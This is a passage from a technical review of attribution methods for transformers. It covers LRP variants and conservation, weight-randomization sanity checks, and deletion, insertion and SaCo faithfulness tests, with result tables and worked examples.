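Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's standard deviation as fixed numbers during the backward pass, then compute gradient times input as usual. This adds one instruction to the code for each attention head and each LayerNorm. The method takes 0.012 seconds per text, compared with 0.017 for ordinary gradient times input. Later papers call it CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

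With these changes, the scores nearly added up to the model's output. Ali and colleagues attribute the small losses to constant terms in linear layers. With the ordinary gradient, the totals for a model that classified handwritten digits were almost anticorrelated with its output. Generic Attention Explainability's scores did not add up to the output either, though its developers did not design them to.

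For an insertion test, Ali and colleagues replaced each text with placeholder tokens, restored the highest-scored words first, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. For molecules they restored atoms instead of words. Some of the results, where higher is better, were:

| Method | Full film reviews | Film review sentences | Emotion in tweets | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
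| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.624 |
| Generic Attention Explainability | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
| Same, attention constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| Same, normalizer constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| Same, both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.707 |

The method with both corrections came first on all nine datasets. Even uncorrected gradient times input beat Generic Attention Explainability on six of them. Most of the improvement came from correcting the normalizer, and holding only attention constant made the results slightly worse on two datasets.

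### The corrected methods are products too

CP-LRP still multiplies an activation by a gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes this family of methods as $R(x)=x\odot\widetilde\nabla_x S$, where the tilde marks a gradient computed with modified rules.

Inside an attention head, the resemblance to the attention-gradient product is even closer. With the attention weights held constant, the relevance that one head passes to the value vector of token $j$ is

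$$v_j\cdot\frac{\widetilde\partial S_c}{\partial v_j}=\sum_i A_{ij}\left(\frac{\widetilde\partial S_c}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j\right)=\sum_i A_{ij}\,\widetilde G_{ij}$$

This is the sum of a column of $A\odot G$, with a corrected gradient in place of the ordinary one. The dispute is therefore more about which gradient to use than about whether to multiply. After this step, Generic Attention Explainability discards negative products and multiplies the layers' matrices together, while CP-LRP keeps the signs and continues the backward pass through the feed-forward steps and residual paths to the input.

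### Passing relevance through attention

Because CP-LRP holds attention constant, no relevance reaches the queries and keys, and the attributions leave out a word's effect on where the model attends. In the question "Where was she born?", for example, the word "where" may matter because it directs the model's attention to a place name. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) therefore derived rules for passing relevance through the attention weights as well.

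A head multiplies each attention weight by a value. Giving both factors the full relevance of their product would double the total, so AttnLRP gives each factor half. It does the same when the model multiplies queries by keys. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values, which average a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. If two factors are both indispensable, their Shapley values are equal.

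For the softmax, let $z_i$ be a matching score, $a_i$ the resulting attention weight and $R_i$ the relevance that reaches this weight. The matching score then receives

$$z_i\Big(R_i-a_i\sum_k R_k\Big)$$

Softmax turns matching scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the weights receive relevance of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, AttnLRP gives the matching scores 0.47, −0.14 and 0, so only about a third of the total relevance passes further back through the model. AttnLRP assigns the rest to a bias term, because softmax produces non-zero weights even when every matching score is zero. Achtibat and colleagues count this share as preserved, although no token receives it.

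AttnLRP also changes how relevance passes through the non-linear units in feed-forward layers. It passes all of a unit's relevance back to the unit's input, which is equivalent to replacing the unit's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. This addresses saturation. In the earlier three-link example, where every product was zero, the ratio is 0.5 (an output of 1 from a weighted sum of 2). The links therefore get 0.75, 0.25 and 0 before AttnLRP splits each amount between weight and value. These match the scores from averaging the gradient along a path, but require only one backward pass. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that CP-LRP originally lacked this correction.

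Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by removing the lowest-scored parts first, then the highest-scored parts first, and measuring the area between the two curves. Higher is better:

| Method | ViT-B-16, photographs | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic Attention Explainability | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with noise reduction | 6.06 | – | – |
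| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP did best throughout, but on Wikipedia the attention-gradient product clearly beat CP-LRP, which corrects attention and normalization in the way Ali and colleagues proposed. Switching CP-LRP to AttnLRP's rules in the attention layers alone raised its score to 9.49, still below the product's. The rest of AttnLRP's gain over CP-LRP came from the feed-forward layers, where Llama 2 multiplies two activations together.

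On photographs, almost all the improvement came from the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. Achtibat and colleagues tuned its strength by searching over settings. The γ-rule corrects the gradient, but to reduce noise rather than to restore a missing total. The test also removed pixels, so it may favour methods that score each pixel over attention-gradient products, which score whole patches.

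Achtibat and colleagues also criticise Transformer Attribution, which multiplies propagated relevance by an ordinary gradient. They argue that the result approximates squared relevance, so a token's score is no longer its share of the output.

### Comparison with leaving out one token

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested CP-LRP and AttnLRP by masking one token at a time in BERT, recording the change in the class score, and correlating these changes with each method's scores. The study used single sentences from film reviews (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). It also measured the gap between removing the lowest-scored parts first and removing the highest-scored parts first.

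| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On SST, the simpler CP-LRP matched individual removals much better, even though AttnLRP had a slightly larger removal gap. On IMDB the correlations were almost equal, perhaps because words in long reviews overlap more in what they convey. You et al. did not test an attention-gradient product, so their results don't show how either method compares with one.

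They blame AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on the slope at the current matching scores. When the scores are large but similar, the slope can completely miss the effect of removing a token. To locate the problem, they held attention constant in some of BERT's 12 layers and used AttnLRP in the others. On SST, holding it constant in the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly higher than holding it constant in all 12. The first six layers gave only 0.29, and the best single layer, the tenth, gave 0.32.

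You and colleagues conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and late layers. Their evidence comes mainly from SST. On IMDB, holding attention constant in the first nine layers gave the best correlation, 0.30, while holding it constant in only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

### The same total can be split in different ways

A method that gave the whole class score to the first word of every text would satisfy conservation. You et al. give a more precise objection using the function $y=x_1x_2x_3$, with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and output 24. AttnLRP's rule splits the relevance equally between the two factors at each multiplication, so the inputs' shares depend on the order of multiplication, even though the function and the total relevance stay the same. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$,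 they get 12, 6 and 6.

Setting any one of the three inputs to zero reduces the output by 24, so the removal effects add up to 72. A method that matched these effects exactly would therefore fail a conservation test.

You et al. found the same dependence on calculation order in two small digit classifiers that used attention without softmax. The classifiers computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other. Their correlations with the effects of removing pixels were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both classifiers, but these were not faithful to removal either, with a correlation of −0.37 with the removal effects.

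One reply is that a standard transformer has a softmax between its two matrix products, so nobody can regroup them this way. You et al. acknowledge that this rules out a direct test. Achtibat et al. also accept that many different splits preserve the total, but they require a faithful split to approximate the original function's behaviour too, which is why they derive their rules from local approximations. The case for a particular split then rests on the quality of the approximation and on tests of the scores. Conservation mainly helps detect lost relevance.

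### HiLRP and the conservation test

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, extended this approach to image transformers that merge patches between layers or restrict attention to small windows. They sort the operations in these models into four types:

- Linear maps preserve the total, apart from constant terms.
- Rearranging tokens preserves it exactly.
- Multiplying two activations doubles it if both factors receive full relevance.
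- Normalization can reduce it to zero.

HiLRP holds one factor constant in each product and the divisor constant in each normalization. It handles attention the way CP-LRP does, because this retained 0.82 of the relevance in a test where AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier LRP methods for transformers also violate conservation by ignoring positional encodings, which give the model information about word order.

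To test conservation, Nishankar and colleagues divided the total relevance of the pixels by the class score, so perfect conservation gives 1. They compared HiLRP with a version of AttnLRP that used ordinary gradients wherever AttnLRP had no rule. They also ran the pointing game, which measures how often the highest-scored pixel lies on the labelled object.

| Model | Total, AttnLRP | Total, HiLRP | Pointing, AttnLRP | Pointing, HiLRP |
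|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

HiLRP avoids totals of zero but still loses between 23% and 87% of the class score by the time it reaches the pixels. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this loss to the γ-rule in the early layers. Conservation is exact only for individual operations on tokens.

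AttnLRP's pointing scores stayed high even where its relevance added up to zero. Nishankar and colleagues warn that the pointing game therefore can't detect invalid attributions, but the result may also mean that total relevance has little to do with which pixels rank highest. The pointing game is weak evidence of faithfulness, since the objects in these photographs are mostly large and central, and a model may rely on the background.

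To check the split separately, Nishankar and colleagues compared the scores with estimated Shapley values for image regions, using 50 images. HiLRP's rank correlation with these values was 0.53 on Swin-T, 0.53 on PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. Integrated Gradients, whose scores also add up by design, had correlations of 0.19 to 0.28. Grad-CAM, whose scores are not designed to add up, did not differ significantly from HiLRP on the first two models, but its correlation fell to 0.08 on EfficientViT-B2.

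The study compared HiLRP with an attention-gradient method on only two models, because it treats such methods as undefined for architectures without standard global attention. In the pointing game, the attention-gradient method scored 0.74 to HiLRP's 0.70 on ViT-B, and 0.86 to HiLRP's 0.90 on DeiT-B. With 100 images per model, each difference is only four images and could easily be due to chance.

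## Do products pass randomization tests?

Attribution scores can add up to a model's output and still depend very little on what the model learned. Randomization tests check for this fault. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the versions that most later studies use. In that paper, a method that multiplies two factors failed even though one of the factors passed.

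### The two tests and how to score them

The weight randomization test compares a trained network's attributions with those from the same network with random weights. Researchers usually randomize the layers in a cascade, starting with the output layer and adding one layer at a time down to the input, and compare the attributions at every step. They can also randomize only one layer.

In the label randomization test, researchers train a second model on shuffled training labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until it fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could do this only by memorizing them, so it did no better than chance on new images. If a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces an attribution that looks the same as the one from a model trained on the real diagnoses, the attribution doesn't explain the link between the scan and the diagnosis.

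Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues used four:

- Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels.
- The same correlation after removing the signs, so that strong evidence for and strong evidence against a class both count as important.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small areas.
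- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of edges.

Comparing maps of photographs with pure noise gave values within 0.005 of zero on all four measures, so a high value indicates a real resemblance.

### A product with one failing factor

Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient for each pixel but sets negative values to zero every time the backward pass goes through one of the network's non-linear units. It produces sharp, detailed maps. Grad-CAM produces coarse ones, because it works with the small feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel to get a map that is detailed and also specific to a class:

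$$E_{\text{Guided Grad-CAM}}=E_{\text{Grad-CAM}}\odot E_{\text{Guided Backpropagation}}$$

Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3 in 17 steps and ran the same test on smaller networks that classified digits and clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, so both passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. On an X-ray of a child's hand, the Guided Backpropagation map from a model trained to estimate bone age was virtually indistinguishable from the map from a model with entirely random weights.

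Grad-CAM probably could not make the product pass the test because its map is smooth. Within any small area, the map multiplies all the pixels by nearly the same number, so the outlines from Guided Backpropagation remain. Adebayo and colleagues found that these outlines closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no model.

Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than the summary suggests. On Inception v3, its maps stayed highly similar by SSIM throughout the cascade, much like those of the two failing methods. Guided Grad-CAM doesn't always fail. *TorchEsegeta* (2021) tested networks that outline structures in medical images and found that Guided Grad-CAM depended on the weights more than any other method. Its maps disappeared completely at the first stage of randomization. A product can disappear this way when either factor drops to zero everywhere.

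Guided Backpropagation's failure on randomization tests doesn't imply that attention-gradient products will fail, although many of them also set negative values to zero. Grad-SAM and Generic Attention Explainability do this after computing ordinary gradients, whereas Guided Backpropagation does it during the backward pass, which changes the gradients in every earlier layer.

### Input times gradient: the picture survives and the signs do not

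Gradient times input gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of Inception v3, the method's map still showed the outline of a bird and remained substantially similar to the original map by unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and a comparison of edge directions. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Integrated Gradients, which also multiplies by the input, behaved the same way.

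To find out why, they replaced the gradient with two unrelated random vectors, $u$ and $v$, multiplied each by the same photograph $x$, and compared $x\odot u$ with $x\odot v$. The two maps looked alike because both looked like the photograph.

Logarithms show how strong the effect should be. The logarithm of $|x_iu_i|$ is $\log|x_i|+\log|u_i|$, and only the second part changes when $v$ replaces $u$. If the first part has variance $p$ across pixels and the second has variance $q$, the correlation between the two maps, ignoring signs, is

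$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

The correlation is 0.5 when both factors vary equally and 0.75 when the photograph varies three times as much, even though the gradients are unrelated. The signed correlation is zero because the signs of $u$ and $v$ agree only half the time. A factor that doesn't depend on the learned weights can therefore dominate the size of a product while the other factor determines its sign.

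*A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) objects that part of the apparent failure of Integrated Gradients came from the choice of measure. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each of these pixels a score of zero in every network, trained or not. These shared zeros raise the unsigned correlation, which exceeds 0.8 even when two otherwise random maps share zeros in only half their pixels.

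When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the unsigned correlation fell sharply as soon as they randomized the output layer, then levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying the digits by random vectors gave almost the same value, 0.424, so the remaining similarity came from the input image. With the signs restored, the correlation dropped to zero. The sum of the scores also approached zero, but the usual visualizations don't show this because the software rescales every map to the same range of colours. Sundararajan and Taly concluded that the test had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy, but added that they had not shown it to be trustworthy either.

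As a more direct check, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed Integrated Gradients on Inception with and without the final multiplication by the input. Without it, the SSIM between the maps before and after randomization was almost half as high. On a BERT model that classified sentences from film reviews, randomization completely changed the attributions from both versions, with a median cosine similarity near zero. A token's vector lacks the visible structure of a photograph, and summing the products over the vector lets positive and negative values cancel.

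Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing such attributions with and without the multiplier to see how much it contributes. Failure can also have other causes, since Guided Backpropagation fails without a multiplier.

### Whether attention can dominate in the same way

Unlike the input image, attention depends on the model's learned weights, because the model computes it from queries and keys. Randomizing the whole network therefore changes both factors of an attention-gradient product. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that its attention-based maps became incoherent when the weights of DeiT's attention layers were randomized. The evidence is a set of example images rather than a measurement.

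Small random weights also make all the matching scores similar, so softmax divides attention almost equally. With 196 patches, each gets about 0.005. The gradients then determine most of the product's ranking.

Partly randomizing a model, however, can leave some attention weights unchanged. Information flows from the lower layers to the upper ones, so randomizing the top six of 12 layers leaves the attention weights in the bottom six exactly as they were for the same image. In those layers, attention is a fixed factor, like the photograph in gradient times input, and an attention-gradient product may look stable halfway through a cascade for the same reason.

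Rectification also removes evidence of randomization. Gradient times input changed mainly in sign under randomization, and rectified methods discard the signs. If the gradients are random, about half the products in each head are negative and are set to zero, but averaging over heads hides most of this. With 12 heads and independent signs, a link gets a score of zero only if all 12 products are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 4,096.

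### Gradient Attention Rollout on medical images

The most direct evidence comes from *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, July 2026). Angelakis built a very small image transformer, with about 250,000 parameters and two attention layers, and trained it on seven sets of medical images, including blood cells, chest X-rays and retinal scans, using 50 images per class. Angelakis then applied several attribution methods to the same trained models, with 1,200 attributions per method.

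In the table below, lower is better for deletion and higher is better for the rest. SaCo measures, from −1 to 1, how well the scores of groups of patches match the effect of removing them. The last column gives the rank correlation with patch occlusion, which covers each patch in turn and measures the change in the output.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | SaCo | Correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
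| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.279 | 0.423 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.302 | 0.384 | 0.304 | 0.047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.310 | 0.388 | 0.220 | 0.036 |
| The model's built-in patch scores | 0.339 | 0.364 | 0.207 | 0.108 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.341 | 0.364 | 0.188 | 0.109 |
| RISE (covers random sets of patches) | 0.356 | 0.385 | 0.089 | 0.011 |
| Patch occlusion | 0.302 | 0.409 | 0.602 | 1 (by definition) |
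| Random scores | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Gradient Attention Rollout performed best among the practical methods on all four measures. Only patch occlusion, which measures removal effects directly, had a higher SaCo score. Gradient Attention Rollout took 22 milliseconds per image, compared with 81 for occlusion and 623 for Integrated Gradients, but its correlation with occlusion was low, at 0.196.

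Next, Angelakis replaced all the model's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after on four images from each dataset, 28 in total. Cosine similarity is 1 when two maps are proportional. Overlap is the fraction of the top 10% of patches that the two maps share, which would be about 0.10 by chance.

| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
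| Attention Rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| The model's built-in patch scores | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Gradient Attention Rollout failed completely on cosine similarity, because its maps appeared unchanged when the model's weights were randomized. It passed on rank correlation and overlap. Only about three of the roughly 20 patches it ranked highest with the trained model were still in the top 20 with random weights, and two would be expected by chance.

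A nearly uniform map produces this combination of low rank correlation and high cosine similarity. Suppose the trained model gives four patches scores of 1.02, 1.01, 0.99 and 0.98, and the random model gives them 0.98, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.02. The rank correlation is −1 because the order has reversed, but the cosine is 3.999/4.001, or 0.9995, which rounds to 1.000, because the differences between the scores are so small relative to the scores themselves.

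More generally, let $s$ be the standard deviation of a map's scores divided by their mean, and let $r$ be the ordinary linear (Pearson) correlation between two maps with the same $s$. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{1+rs^2}{1+s^2}$$

With $r=-0.13$, a cosine that rounds to 1.000 requires an $s$ of about 0.02 or less, so the scores from Gradient Attention Rollout must typically have been within about 2% of their average. If they had typically differed from it by 50%, the same correlation would have given a cosine of 0.77.

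The maps were probably so flat because of the model's design. It has no class token, so Angelakis averaged the rows of the final matrix over all 196 patches. Gradient Attention Rollout adds an identity matrix in each layer, and averaging that matrix's rows gives every patch the same score, 1/196. The class score is also an average over patches, so each attention weight affects it only slightly and has a small gradient. Multiplying attention by these gradients gives values that are tiny next to the 1s on the identity matrix's diagonal. The map is therefore nearly uniform, and the ranking of patches comes entirely from slight differences in their scores. Attention Rollout adds the same identity matrix but doesn't multiply by small gradients, which fits its lower cosine of 0.861.

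The right measure depends on how people use the map. Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the patches, so rank correlation and overlap are the relevant checks on those results. Angelakis interprets the method's strong scores cautiously because of the high cosine, but the cosine doesn't show whether the order depends on learned weights. The high cosine is a reason for caution when reading the raw sizes of the attributions, which suggest that all patches matter almost equally. It also weakens another apparent strength of the method, a cosine of 1.000 when slight noise was added to the images, because a flat map would get that score whatever the model did.

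Other studies use measures that miss different kinds of change. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation, so the complete reversal in the four-patch example would count as no change. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), randomizing the classification layer reduced the rank correlation between the maps more than the linear correlation.

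In Angelakis's comparison, multiplying by gradients seems to have made the ranking more dependent on the learned weights, the opposite of what happened with Guided Grad-CAM. Attention Rollout kept the most of its original ranking after randomization, with an overlap of 0.259, and adding gradients lowered this to 0.141. Angelakis describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly sensitive method on every measure, but it kept more of its top patches than Gradient Attention Rollout did.

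But the comparison is small, and the 28 results may not be independent. The model has no information about position, so identical patches, such as plain background, get identical attention whatever the weights are. Large groups of these patches can move up or down the ranking together, which may be why some correlations are below zero. The models were also weak on several tasks, with F1 scores from 0.27 to 0.73 on the five datasets with more than two classes. Angelakis did not test shuffled labels or a cascade, so the study can't show whether unchanged attention in the lower layers would keep the product's maps stable.

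### Objections to randomization tests

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing the weight randomization test as a necessary condition for even the simplest attribution method. A method that gives the same map for a trained and an untrained model can't help anyone find out what went wrong in training. But researchers have also ranked methods by how much their maps change under randomization, and *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a mistake.

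One study compared the randomization test with a deletion test, which replaces the highest-scored regions with blurred copies, on three image networks and 1,000 photographs. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP scored poorly under randomization but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in the deletion test. A map can therefore highlight regions that matter even if it would have looked much the same for an untrained network, perhaps because the most distinct object in a photograph usually contains the evidence for its class.

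Part of the discrepancy comes from noise. Binder and colleagues proved that if two maps are not negatively correlated, their expected SSIM is lowest when they are uncorrelated, and random noise achieves this. A noisy attribution therefore scores better than a clean one, even if the noise is unrelated to the model, which gives methods based on noisy gradients an advantage.

The other part comes from the model, which changes less than the test assumes. If the lower layers discard a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave it out before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of channels has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of equal size. If the stronger group raises a unit's input, the chance that the weaker group raises it more under random weights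 is at most about 3%.

Residual paths preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, a network with such paths, the scores for its 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map barely changed, as it should when the outputs are so similar. Transformers have residual paths around every attention and feed-forward step, so randomizing a single layer should leave a faithful attribution partly intact too. Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization has any effect.

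The outcome also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that some methods failed because of the tasks Adebayo and colleagues chose, not because their maps don't depend on the model. For example, the strokes of a handwritten digit are the only thing visible in the picture and also the evidence for its class, so a good map looks like a copy of the picture. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two fixes to the test. One averages out noise in the attributions before comparing them. The other replaces similarity measures with a measure of how much more complex a map becomes after full randomization.

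A method can also be designed to pass. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, computed gradient times input for every class and kept a pixel only if the chosen class had the highest positive score for it, or the lowest negative one. With random weights, every class is equally likely to have that score, so with 1,000 classes only one or two pixels in a thousand are kept and the map is almost blank. The test then registers a large change, although every remaining score is a pixel multiplied by its gradient. Comparing classes removes pixels that support many of them equally, which may well be an improvement, but passing the test doesn't establish that the pixels left in a trained model's map are the ones the model used.

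Random scores, redrawn each time, would pass any test that counts change as success, because two sets would agree only by chance. In Angelakis's study, random scores got 0.005 on SaCo, while Gradient Attention Rollout got 0.470. This gap is much better evidence that Gradient Attention Rollout's ranking reflects the model than its low rank correlation after randomization, which random scores would also produce.

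## How products score on deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness than randomization tests, because they check whether the highest-scored parts of an input affect the output. In most published tests of this kind, attention multiplied by gradients scores better than attention alone. Few studies also test the attention gradient alone, and the tests have faults that can change which method scores best.

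### Flipping a classifier's decision

One early comparison, *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), did include the gradient alone. Serrano and Smith trained 24 text classifiers to sort questions by topic or predict review ratings. Only 16 of them had an encoder, which mixes information between words or sentences before the final attention layer weights them.

For each text, they removed items from the final attention layer one at a time, rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one, until the predicted class changed. They ordered the removals randomly, by attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to that weight, or by the product of the two. A ranking is better if it changes the prediction with fewer removals.

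In models with encoders, the product often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient to flip the decision, and both did far better than attention. In each of the 16 models, texts where the gradient flipped the decision sooner than attention outnumbered texts where attention was sooner by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without encoders, attention did at least as well as the gradient, and the product still often needed the fewest removals.

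The design of these classifiers gave the product an advantage. After the final attention layer, only a linear layer and a softmax remain. With two classes and no constant term, the decision depends on the sign of $\sum_j a_jm_j$, where $a_j$ is an item's attention weight and $m_j$ is how much more its vector supports the predicted class than the other class. Rescaling the weights cannot change that sign, so removing the largest products first flips the decision in the fewest possible steps. The gradient ranks items by $m_j$ alone. An invented example with four items shows the difference:

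| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Support for the predicted class | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | −5 |
| Product | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The products add up to 0.6. Removing B, the item with the largest product, leaves −0.2, so a single removal flips the decision. Ranking by attention would remove A first and ranking by gradient would remove C first, and in both cases the decision would flip only after B was removed as well.

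The real classifiers had five or ten classes, so the product's order was only approximately the best one. Its narrow lead over the gradient is still unimpressive, given how well the setting suited it. In most layers of a transformer, the class score is not a linear function of the attention weights, so the product's order is no longer guaranteed to be the best.

With every ranking, it often took many removals to change the model's decision, especially in models with recurrent encoders, which read the whole text in sequence. Serrano and Smith suspect that these encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words across many positions. When the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, the decision changed after far fewer removals. A list of hundreds of words is of little use as an explanation, even if it is the shortest list that changes the decision.

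### Masking pixels in image transformers

Chefer and colleagues tested Transformer Attribution on ViT-Base, an image transformer, using the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They masked the highest-scored pixels first and measured the area under the accuracy curve between 10% and 90% masked. They also ran the test in the opposite order, where a good attribution should preserve accuracy for longer. Chefer and colleagues later repeated both tests with Generic Attention Explainability. These are the results for attributions of the predicted class:

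| Method | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Attention Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Grad-CAM on the last attention layer | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Generic Attention Explainability | 17.32 | 54.61 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Same, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Same, attention instead of its gradient | 18.23 | 52.88 |

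Attention Rollout and Generic Attention Explainability combine layers in almost the same way, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of multiplying by rectified gradients. Generic Attention Explainability scored 2.7 points better in one order and 1.5 points better in the other.

Not every way of using gradients helped. Grad-CAM did worse than plain attention from the same layer, perhaps because it averages the gradients in each head instead of multiplying each attention weight by its own gradient. The last-layer version of Transformer Attribution keeps a separate gradient for each attention weight and did much better than both, although it also uses propagated relevance.

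The last row of the table shows how much the attention gradient contributed to Transformer Attribution. Chefer and colleagues replaced it with the attention weights, so the method multiplied relevance by attention. The results worsened by 1.2 points when the highest-scored pixels were removed first and by 1.3 when the lowest-scored were. With the highest-scored pixels removed first, this version still beat Attention Rollout by 1.8 points, so relevance contributed more of the improvement than the gradient did. In the opposite order, it did slightly worse than Attention Rollout, so the improvement depended on the gradient. The ablation doesn't include a version that uses the gradient without relevance.

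Both methods did better when they explained the true class instead of the predicted one. For Generic Attention Explainability, the scores improved to 16.72 and 55.67. Chefer and colleagues take this as a sign that the maps are class-specific. Part of the gain may come from the test itself, since it measures accuracy against the true label, which is the class these maps explain.

They also removed words or image regions from 10,000 questions about pictures. On LXMERT, a model in which text and image attend to each other, accuracy stayed high after they removed more than 80% of the image regions, starting with the lowest-scored. Accuracy stayed above zero even with every region removed, because the model could often guess the answer from the question. On question words, the method performed about as well as Transformer Attribution.

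### SaCo

Deletion tests remove parts cumulatively, so the lowest-scored pixels disappear only when most of the picture has already gone. They also ignore the sizes of the scores. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, designed SaCo to avoid both problems. The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by score and split them into $K$ groups of equal size, usually ten. The score $s_i$ of group $i$ is the sum of its pixels' scores.
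2. Replace one group at a time with the image's mean value, leave the rest of the picture intact, and record the fall $d_i$ in the predicted class's probability.
3. For every pair of groups, take the difference between their scores. Count it as positive if the higher-scored group also caused at least as large a fall, and as negative otherwise.
4. Add up these signed differences and divide by the sum of their absolute values.

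In symbols, with the groups in descending order of score,

$$\text{SaCo}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\pm(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}(s_i-s_j)}$$

where the sign is positive if $d_i\ge d_j$. A perfect ordering gives 1, a completely reversed one gives −1, and random scores should average zero.

Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, respectively. The first group has the highest score and causes the largest drop, so its score differences from the other two, 3 and 5, are added. The second group scores higher than the third but causes a smaller drop, so their difference, 2, is subtracted. Dividing the total, 6, by the sum of all three differences, 10, gives 0.6.

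SaCo uses the sizes of the scores but only the order of the removal effects, so a map can get a SaCo of 1 even if its scores are far out of proportion to those effects. The formula can also favor concentrated maps. If the three groups had scores of 8, 1.1 and 0.9, the ranking and the mistake would be the same, but SaCo would rise from 0.60 to 0.97 because the misordered pair would have almost no weight.

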